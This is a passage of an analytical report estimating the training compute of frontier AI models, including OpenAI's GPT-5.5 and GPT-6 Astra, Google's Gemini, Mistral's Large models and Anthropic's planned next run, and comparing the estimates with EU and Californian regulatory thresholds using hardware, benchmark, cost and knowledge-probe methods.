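The choice of estimate for GPT-4.5 also affects the comparison with GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5's median estimate of 5 × 10^25 is only 22% lower, which is well within the error of either estimate. Epoch AI would then have had little basis for calling it "very likely" that GPT-5 used less compute. The claim makes more sense with the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5.

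### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that the easy gains from post-training were running out just as OpenAI was about to get many more chips, some of them at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. It also said the prediction could be wrong because OpenAI might run short of good pre-training data or reinforcement learning tasks, and because it is unclear what compute to count when a larger model writes the training data for a smaller one.

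OpenAI released a new base model before GPT-6. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes it as the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. *GPT 6*, a page that collects reports about OpenAI's models, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling it "a new base, as a new pre-train". In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), which EU law requires, OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion text tokens. With that much training text, GPT-5.5 is over the European threshold if it has more than about 167 billion active parameters.

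It is harder to say whether GPT-5.5 used more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI certainly had enough chips, but it also had enough to exceed that threshold with GPT-5 and probably didn't. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.5 produces each token as fast as GPT-5.4. That would suggest the models are similar in size if they run on the same hardware, but OpenAI may have moved to faster chips.

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as the product of its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, though he would not discuss the model's size or architecture.

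Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the source for the type of chip. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes him as giving about 100,000 "Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The article's text calls these server racks, while its headline calls them GPUs. The headline must be right, because each rack holds 72 GPUs and taking the text literally would put the cluster at 7.2 million GPUs.

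OpenAI has not disclosed the length of the run, the number format or the utilisation. The scenarios below use the speed of Nvidia's GB200, as the ones for Colossus 2 did.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run on 100,000 chips | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

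All three are above 10^26. In the low scenario, the run would have to be shorter than 23 days to stay under California's threshold.

Epoch AI's prediction was very probably correct. The middle scenario exceeds the high figure for GPT-4.5, and the low scenario is below GPT-4.5's central estimate only because it combines a very short run with slow chips. OpenAI's description also supports the prediction, although "largest" might refer to the number of chips rather than total compute. If GPT-4.5 took 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, Astra's cluster would match that in 65 days at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation.

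The hundredfold rule predicted GPT-6's training compute no better than GPT-5's. Starting from GPT-4, it gives 2 × 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6, which would take Astra's cluster about 32 years in 8-bit at 40% utilisation. Astral Codex Ten assumed that each generation would cost 30 times as much as the last, which put GPT-6 at $75 billion, but cautioned that OpenAI might use the name for a model less than a full generation ahead.

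That caveat was justified. According to a press report reproduced in *GPT 6*, OpenAI had not decided shortly before the release whether to call the model GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7. If it had chosen the second name, Epoch AI's prediction about "GPT-6" would still be unresolved, even though the training run would have been the same. Forecasts are easier to score if they refer to a developer's next new base model, or to its largest run before a given date.

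You's forecast is similarly hard to check against Astra. He told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Astra's total may be above or below 10^27 FLOP, but the chip count covers the whole run, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of it was pre-training. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't give the compute used for each.

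The announcement also shows how much an estimate of training compute based on capability would depend on the choice of test. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra scores 61.2 and OpenAI's previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 60.9, which suggests that the two models are about the same size. But on Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scores 64.6% and Sol scores 22.4%, which suggests a huge advance.

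Prices are also a poor guide to training compute. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, and Lockwood lists $75 for GPT-4.5. A model's price reflects what it costs to run on the hardware available at the time, as well as what competitors charge.

Some of the compute behind Astra is hard to classify legally. Other models played a significant role in supervising its training, and the compute they used may count in Europe if it contributed to Astra's capabilities. Brockman said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. Training that changes the model's behaviour presumably counts towards the total, while safety tests of the finished model do not. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. The compute used to generate that data may count in Europe but not in California.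 Excluding any of these items would still leave Astra above both thresholds.

The next run could be much larger. Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. If OpenAI trained one model on all of them, in 8-bit precision at 30% utilisation, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

### Several names, one base model

OpenAI releases models so often that a monitor who treated each name as a new training run would count far too many runs. The useful unit to track is the pre-training run. A release can relate to a pre-training run in several ways, each of which affects the total differently.

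Some newer releases are only different settings for an existing model. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5, working on several attempts at each answer in parallel. This takes more compute per answer but adds nothing to training compute.

Training an updated or reasoning version of a model adds to the base model's compute total. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, whose training took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If reasoning training added 30% to a base at the top of that range, the total would reach 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, although its stated policy is not to count releases built on the same large model separately. If the three share a pre-training run, the European Commission would treat them as one model.

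It is less clear how to add up a family that branches. Epoch AI allows up to 100% of GPT-4o's base compute for its other updates, such as the version that generates images. Taking every high figure at once, the family's total is

5 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP,

even though no single version need have taken 10^26 by itself. The case is extreme, but it shows why a monitor should record two numbers for each release, one for the base plus that version's own later training and one for the whole family.

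Small models must be assessed separately because they can fall below a threshold that the larger versions exceed. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o mini between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 too. If OpenAI made such a model by distillation, the company can leave the larger model's training out of the European count.

| Release | Base model | Training compute | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
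|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Its own | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | Very probably | No |
| o1, o3 | Presumably GPT-4o | GPT-4o's plus 1% to 30% | Very probably | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Its own | 6.4 × 10^25, or 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-5 | Smaller than GPT-4.5 | Median 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| GPT-5.5 | New | Too little evidence for a figure | Very probably | Unclear |
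| GPT-6 Astra | New | 1.3 × 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's training-data summaries help sort releases into families. In the entries for GPT-5.5 and Astra, OpenAI says each model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" and that the information also applies to later releases in the same "model lifecycle". A later release without its own summary may therefore belong to an earlier family, as AIAL suggested for GPT-5.6 Sol.

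But these statements do not always fit the press accounts. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states, in the same words, that the model is not a modification. Yet if GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, as the press reported, GPT-5.2 must have used an older base. Perhaps the press description is wrong, or OpenAI does not count a new product built on an old pre-training run as a "modification".

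Under the EU AI Act, OpenAI could have until August 2027 to bring GPT-5.2 into compliance if it was built on an older base, but had to comply from release if it was a new model. OpenAI last updated the summary on 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, which suggests it was not relying on the later deadline.

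## Gemini and Mistral Large: estimating from benchmark scores and cost

Google publishes neither the parameter counts of its main Gemini models nor the number of chips it trains them on, so outsiders cannot apply either of the standard formulas directly. Mistral, a French AI company, disclosed similarly little about its first large model, though it has been more open since late 2025. Analysts instead estimate training compute from public information such as test scores, a remark about training costs, or the model's price and speed. These estimates are rougher than those for DeepSeek or xAI, and several fall close to the European threshold.

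### Reading compute off test scores

Benchmark imputation relies on the correlation between a model's training compute and its test scores. Epoch AI used it for Gemini 1.5 Pro and several other models of that generation, in four steps:

1. Collect scores on tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions), both for the unknown models and for models with known compute.
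2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
3. On each curve, find the unknown model's score and read off the matching compute.
4. Take the median of the results across all the tests.

The curve is S-shaped because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. In its simplest form it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives

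x = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / k.

On a hypothetical test with m = 24.5 and k = 1.5, a model that scores 75% has x ≈ 25.23, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. One more point would raise the estimate by 9% at that score, but by 43% at a score of 95%, where the curve is flatter. A test on which the best models score close to 100% is therefore of little use. Taking the median keeps one odd result from dominating.

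Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Less efficient models need more compute to reach the same score, so including them would have raised the estimates.

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the method gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 60% above the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI finds that a tenfold increase in compute is associated with a gain of about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, so a 60% increase corresponds to only about two and a half points.

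Gemini 1.0 Ultra is more likely to be over the threshold. Epoch AI combined imputation with what it knew about Google's hardware to estimate that the model's training used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold.

### The hold-one-out test

To test how accurate imputation is, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared the estimates with the true figures. In the last three rows of the table, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

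| Model left out | True compute | Estimated compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
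| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Imputation wrongly put two models, Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, above the European threshold of 10^25.

If the estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is off by the average error, the true figure could be as low as 7.3 × 10^24 or as high as 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is below the threshold if the estimate is more than 1.6 times too high, and three of the seven test estimates were too high by more than that. However, seven results from six models are a small sample, and all six models have published parameters. If Google trained more efficiently than Meta and the Chinese developers did, imputation would overestimate Gemini's compute. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have to be more than five times too high for that model to be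 below the threshold.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, tells researchers to exclude imputed compute figures from any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the figures were calculated from those scores.

### Gemini 2.0 and after

Epoch AI does not impute compute for reasoning models. Their scores depend partly on how long they work on each answer, and reasoning training can raise scores a lot for little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1-high scored 77% with a small amount of extra compute. At 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, that 29-point gain would imply about 260 times GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 10^28 FLOP.

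Gemini 2.0 Pro has no estimate either, because it came out later than the models used to fit the curves. Algorithms had improved in the meantime, so imputation would probably have overestimated its training compute.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives newer evidence of how quickly such curves go out of date. It finds that open models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, or 24 points a year. On a year-old curve where each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, that gain would look like a hundredfold increase in compute. Newer models of the same size often train on more data, so some increase would be real, but it would be far less than a hundredfold.

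Epoch AI concludes that Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both likely trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it calls this judgement "speculative" and gives no compute estimate. It reasons that Gemini 2.0 Pro performs at least as well as its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro probably builds on a base model that does too, and that Google has enough chips to train at that scale.

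The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is weak evidence, because the compute estimate for that model is itself uncertain and a later model can match its performance with less compute. Google's resources are stronger evidence, though they show only that it could have used 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, 3,250 H100s or their equivalent reach that total in 90 days, and a cluster of that size is tiny for Google.

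Epoch AI treats two Google video generators, Veo 2 and Veo 3, in much the same way. Video models have no standard tests, so Epoch relied on which outputs people preferred. They preferred Veo 2 to Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and Google has plenty of chips.

No method has replaced imputation for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But the best score on that index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, and the faster growth began roughly when reasoning models appeared. An estimate based on an older relationship between score and compute would therefore overstate the compute used to train Gemini 3.

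Google's resources make it very likely that Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 are above the European threshold. But we can't tell from those resources whether either model is above 10^26 FLOP, because GPT-5 was probably below that figure even though OpenAI had enough chips to exceed it. If Google published a report on either model and said SB 53 required it, that would be much better evidence than any test score.

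### Estimating size from what a model knows

Li's main contribution is a way to estimate a closed model's parameter count by asking it obscure questions. A model can get better at reasoning without getting larger, but it has to store facts that it can't work out, such as the year a minor museum opened. Earlier research suggests that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of rare facts a model can recall indicates its size.

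Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, dropped 89 that proved ambiguous, and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used this relationship to estimate the parameter counts of closed models from their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.5% correctly, which corresponds to about 3.0 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.94 trillion to 9.6 trillion.

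In a hold-one-out test on the open models, half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. The worst misses included a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, estimated at about 490 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but was estimated at about 18 billion. Estimates above 1 trillion parameters are less reliable because Li had hardly any open models of that size for comparison.

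Refusals also distort the results because a refusal gets the same score as a lack of knowledge. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a seventh of the estimate for Opus 4.6. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds. Varying the penalty for wrong answers can also change a developer's estimates two- or threefold. Li removed that penalty after two outside readers found a discrepancy in an earlier version.

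For compute, there is a bigger problem. In mixture-of-experts models, factual knowledge tracks total parameters better than active ones, and the training formula needs the active ones. The open mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek and Mistral activate about 3% to 6% of their parameters, and DeepSeek has trained on 15 to 45 trillion tokens. If Gemini 2.5 Pro is within the same ranges, the low end of Li's interval gives

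6 × (0.03 × 9.4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

and the high end gives

6 × (0.06 × 9.6 × 10^12) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The result could be below both the European and Californian thresholds, between them, or above both. Li's method can't be used for Gemini 3, because Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort the questions by difficulty, which inflates the scores of related models.

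The questions may be more useful for identifying models that share a pre-training run. Independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while versions built on the same parameters do so on 30% to 55% of the questions they both get wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on 2% of the questions they both got wrong, and 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash on 7%. This suggests that Google trained each generation from scratch, in which case the EU's count of training compute restarts with each one.

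The same test suggests that OpenAI retrained its model between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and again for later versions. This conflicts with press accounts that GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. Some of these comparisons rely on as few as 11 questions, and Li considers individual results only suggestive.

### Mistral Large: from cost to compute

For the original Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from a known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. The calculation is the hardware formula with money in place of a chip count:

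C = (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The result was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that would take about 7.7 million chip-hours and cost $15 million at $2 an hour.

This method has several sources of error. The company may have paid less than the advertised price, or may own its chips. "Training cost" can mean the final run alone, or it can include failed attempts, experiments and salaries, which would make the estimate too high. Utilisation is also a guess, and Epoch AI's guide gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. With that range and a price between $1.50 and $3, $15 million would buy from 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate puts Mistral Large only 10% over the threshold, so the cost evidence alone can't show that it crossed.

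Executives are often vague about cost, which widens the range further. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Unlike imputation, the cost method has no published test against models whose compute is known.

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on details of the first model, information about the training cluster and benchmark imputation. Using several kinds of evidence is an improvement, but the estimate is still within the average imputation error of the threshold. Both models were on the market before August 2025, so Mistral has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the EU AI Act.

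### Mistral's models since late 2025

Mistral now publishes parameter counts for its main models, and it has also given the number of chips for the two latest Large models. The number of training tokens is missing, so the last column of the table shows how many it would take to reach 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
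| Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | 675 billion | 41 trillion |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | 128 billion | 13 trillion |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | 49 billion | 1.05 trillion | 34 trillion |

Medium 3.5, which Mistral describes as a dense model, would cross the compute threshold with the fewest training tokens. If Mistral trained it on as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, training took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

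Mistral (2025) trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would take about 98 days to reach 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 49 days with 8-bit ones. The announcement does not include the training time, and the European Open Source AI Index found no information about the pre-training data.

Mistral's only public statement about Large 3's status under the Act is on its legal site, which lists the base model and the version for users as a ["General Purpose AI Model"], without adding "with systemic risk". That suggests the company thinks Large 3 is below the threshold, which is plausible, since the 41 trillion tokens needed to reach it would be a lot for a model from 2025. But the label doesn't prove it, because models with systemic risk are general-purpose models too.

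Large 4 is more likely to have crossed. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, rounds this to 4,000 and adds that training took roughly two months. With 3,800 chips as fast as the GB200s at Colossus 2, a 60-day run gives these results:

| Number format | Utilisation | Training compute | Equivalent pre-training tokens |
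|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20% | 9.8 × 10^24 | 34 trillion |
| 16-bit | 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 67 trillion |
| 8-bit | 30% | 3.0 × 10^25 | 100 trillion |

The last column is a reason to be cautious about the higher estimates. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has the same number of active parameters as Large 4 and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so 67 or 100 trillion tokens for Large 4 would be surprising. Mistral may have had low utilisation or spent much of the two months on post-training, which also counts towards the compute total.

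Even the lowest estimate is only 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold. When Mistral released the parameters later in October, it credited the improvement over the preview to three more weeks of reinforcement learning. At 20% utilisation and 16-bit speed, less than a twentieth of the cluster could have supplied the missing compute in that time. The finished Large 4 therefore probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, unless many of the chips were idle or doing other work during the original two months.

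Large 4 is too new to qualify for the August 2027 deadline. Mistral plans to build new specialised models on it, and under EU rules the compute used to train them would count toward Large 4's total. Mistral let state authorities test Large 4 before releasing the parameters, but this was part of its security testing and does not show how Mistral classifies the model under the Act. An entry for Large 4 on Mistral's legal site would be better evidence.

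Mistral's next training run could be much larger. The company borrowed money in March 2026 to buy 13,800 GB300 chips for a site near Paris, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*. If the chips are about as fast as GB200s, training on all of them in 8-bit at 30% utilisation could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in eight weeks.

### Price and output speed

To produce each token, a chip has to read a model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them. Models with more active parameters therefore tend to be slower and more expensive to run, and an analyst who knows the hardware can estimate the number of active parameters from a model's speed or price. An advantage of this method over Li's questions is that it estimates active parameters, which the training formula uses.

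Mistral's model sizes are public, which allows a small check of whether price tracks size. Large 3 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. Medium 3.5 costs $1.50 and $7.50, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one model*. Medium 3.5 has 3.1 times as many active parameters as Large 3, and its input price is 3 times as high. Its output price is 5 times as high, which would overstate the difference in active parameters. Ranking the two models by price to estimate total size would put the smaller one first, because Large 3 has five times as many total parameters as Medium 3.5.

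Two models from one company are easy to compare. Models from different companies can also differ in profit margin, number format and how many users' requests are processed together. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more. If the number of training tokens could be anywhere from 15 to 45 trillion, an analyst who assumes a figure in the middle could be off by another factor of 1.7, and the two errors together could reach a factor of 3.5.

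A compute estimate based on a guessed model size is easy to mistake for one calculated from published figures. Epoch AI estimates that a mid-2024 version of GLM-4 was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to its notes, the calculation uses 10 trillion tokens, which the developer disclosed, and 200 billion parameters, which is an unsourced outside guess. Whether GLM-4 is over the European threshold therefore depends on that guess.

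## Anthropic's next model: forecasting a run that has not begun

Anthropic has announced roughly when its next large training run will start, but not how big it will be. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pre-training its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

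A forecaster therefore has a start date, some estimates for earlier Claude models, and financial filings that show how much Anthropic spends on computing. These are enough to predict with some confidence that the model will cross both the European and Californian thresholds, though the size of the run remains very uncertain.

### What the announcement fixes and what it leaves open

If the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic had planned to start between 20 and 30 November and will now start between 1 and 11 January 2027. If it had planned to start earlier in November, the delay is longer. January is the earliest the run could start, because a delay of "at least" six weeks could be extended.

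The statement is better evidence than most executives' remarks about future models. Amodei made it while Anthropic was preparing to go public, when misleading investors about its plans could have legal consequences. The company has also acted on it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work such as pre-training and reinforcement learning to projects that include alignment.

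But the next model Anthropic pre-trains may not be the next one it releases. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. If it is true, the first new Claude models of 2027 will come from an older run, and a monitor who attributes them to the January run will get the dates and the compute wrong.

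The delay could make the run slightly larger. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it grows about 17% in six weeks. Research also continues during the delay. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true effect is a little larger.

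### Three earlier Claude models

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The estimate draws on Amodei's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 per H100-hour, 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, this compute would cost about $50 million, which is consistent with his remark.

Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but marks the estimate as speculative. If the true figure were just over a third lower, the model would fall below California's threshold.

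For Claude Mythos, a more powerful model from 2026, outside estimates are near 10^27. One of them is a commentator's calculation, which assumes chips with a combined peak speed of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 40% utilisation and three months of training:

(4 × 10^20) × 0.40 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are assumptions that Anthropic has not confirmed. The assumed speed can at least be compared with estimates of how many chips the company had.

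### How many chips Anthropic has

Anthropic rents nearly all its computing capacity, and its chips come from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these chips into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each type can perform per second. Its estimate for the end of 2025 starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor and may be biased, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

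It then assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about 52% of this power. They provide about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the other chips provide about 977. Epoch AI's median for total power is 1.38 gigawatts, so

718 × 754 + 662 × 977 ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share of the chips from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

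Other evidence partly supports the memo. Epoch AI thinks that an Amazon site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the time, and that Anthropic probably used another 200,000 in Mississippi. Spending fits less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, but the memo's estimate of its power capacity is about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them.

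The commentator's figure for Mythos, 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, is the peak speed of about 202,000 H100s in 8-bit or 404,000 in 16-bit. If Anthropic trained the model around the end of 2025, the run would have used 17% to 34% of the company's chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 implies a similar share. Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and a 90-day run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation would have used 12% to 23% of them.

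Both shares are plausible for a company that also has to serve customers and run experiments. But they depend on two uncertain compute estimates, so they are only a rough guide to what Anthropic will do in 2027.

### What the spending figures add

Anthropic's securities filings are more recent than the chip estimates. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts that revenue at $17 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), by Epoch AI's Josh You, compares this rate of spending, close to $40 billion a year, with the $433 million Anthropic spent in 2023.

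A company has strong reasons to report such numbers accurately in a filing, but the numbers are not always final. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2 November 2026) warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

A forecaster needs a price to convert this spending into chips. TMTPost reports that the total includes $5 billion for short-term compute, which costs considerably more than the same compute under a multi-year contract. If Anthropic paid $3 per H100-hour for the short-term compute and $2 for the rest, it would have bought about 4.1 billion hours, enough to run 1.9 million H100-equivalents all quarter. That is about 60% more than Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

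If Anthropic had spent all those hours training one model in 8-bit at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. This is an upper limit for the quarter at these prices, and any real training run would have been much smaller.

Part of the money pays for answering users' requests, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that computing for requests through those three companies made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Most of Anthropic's computing spending that year went to research and training, but Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

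How Anthropic splits its compute matters more than the exact total. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. Their hypothetical company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. If Anthropic also used 64% for research, and 20% of that went to a final training run, three months of spending would provide 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the run. If the final run's share of research compute were 5%, it would get 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50% it would get 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

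Research spending can also grow without a bigger final training run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when AI helps researchers produce and code more ideas, companies have a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Much of Anthropic's extra capacity may therefore go to experiments, which largely fall outside the European count.

The company's long-term contracts are an even weaker guide to the January run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. These commitments suggest that Anthropic will have far more chips for later models, but much of this capacity won't be available in early 2027.

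### A range for the next model

The forecast uses the hardware formula, with the number of chips expressed as a share of everything Anthropic has. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents available | 2 million | 4 million | 6 million |
| Share used for this run | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Length of run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit |
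| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Pre-training compute | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| Time to reach 10^25 | 2.9 days | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Time to reach 10^26 | 29 days | 3.2 days | 20 hours |
| Cost at $2 per H100-hour | $0.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $10 billion |

The low scenario assumes Anthropic has added hardly any chips since the summer. The middle scenario assumes the number of chips doubles in six months, in line with fourfold growth a year. The high scenario assumes slightly slower growth than in 2025, when Anthropic's capacity grew almost sixfold.

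The highest figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it would require training one model on 1.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what the Indiana site had at the end of 2025. The middle scenario needs 600,000, also more than the site had, so Anthropic would have to use an expanded site or link several sites. Anthropic's mix of chips is another constraint, because training one model on different kinds at once is difficult.

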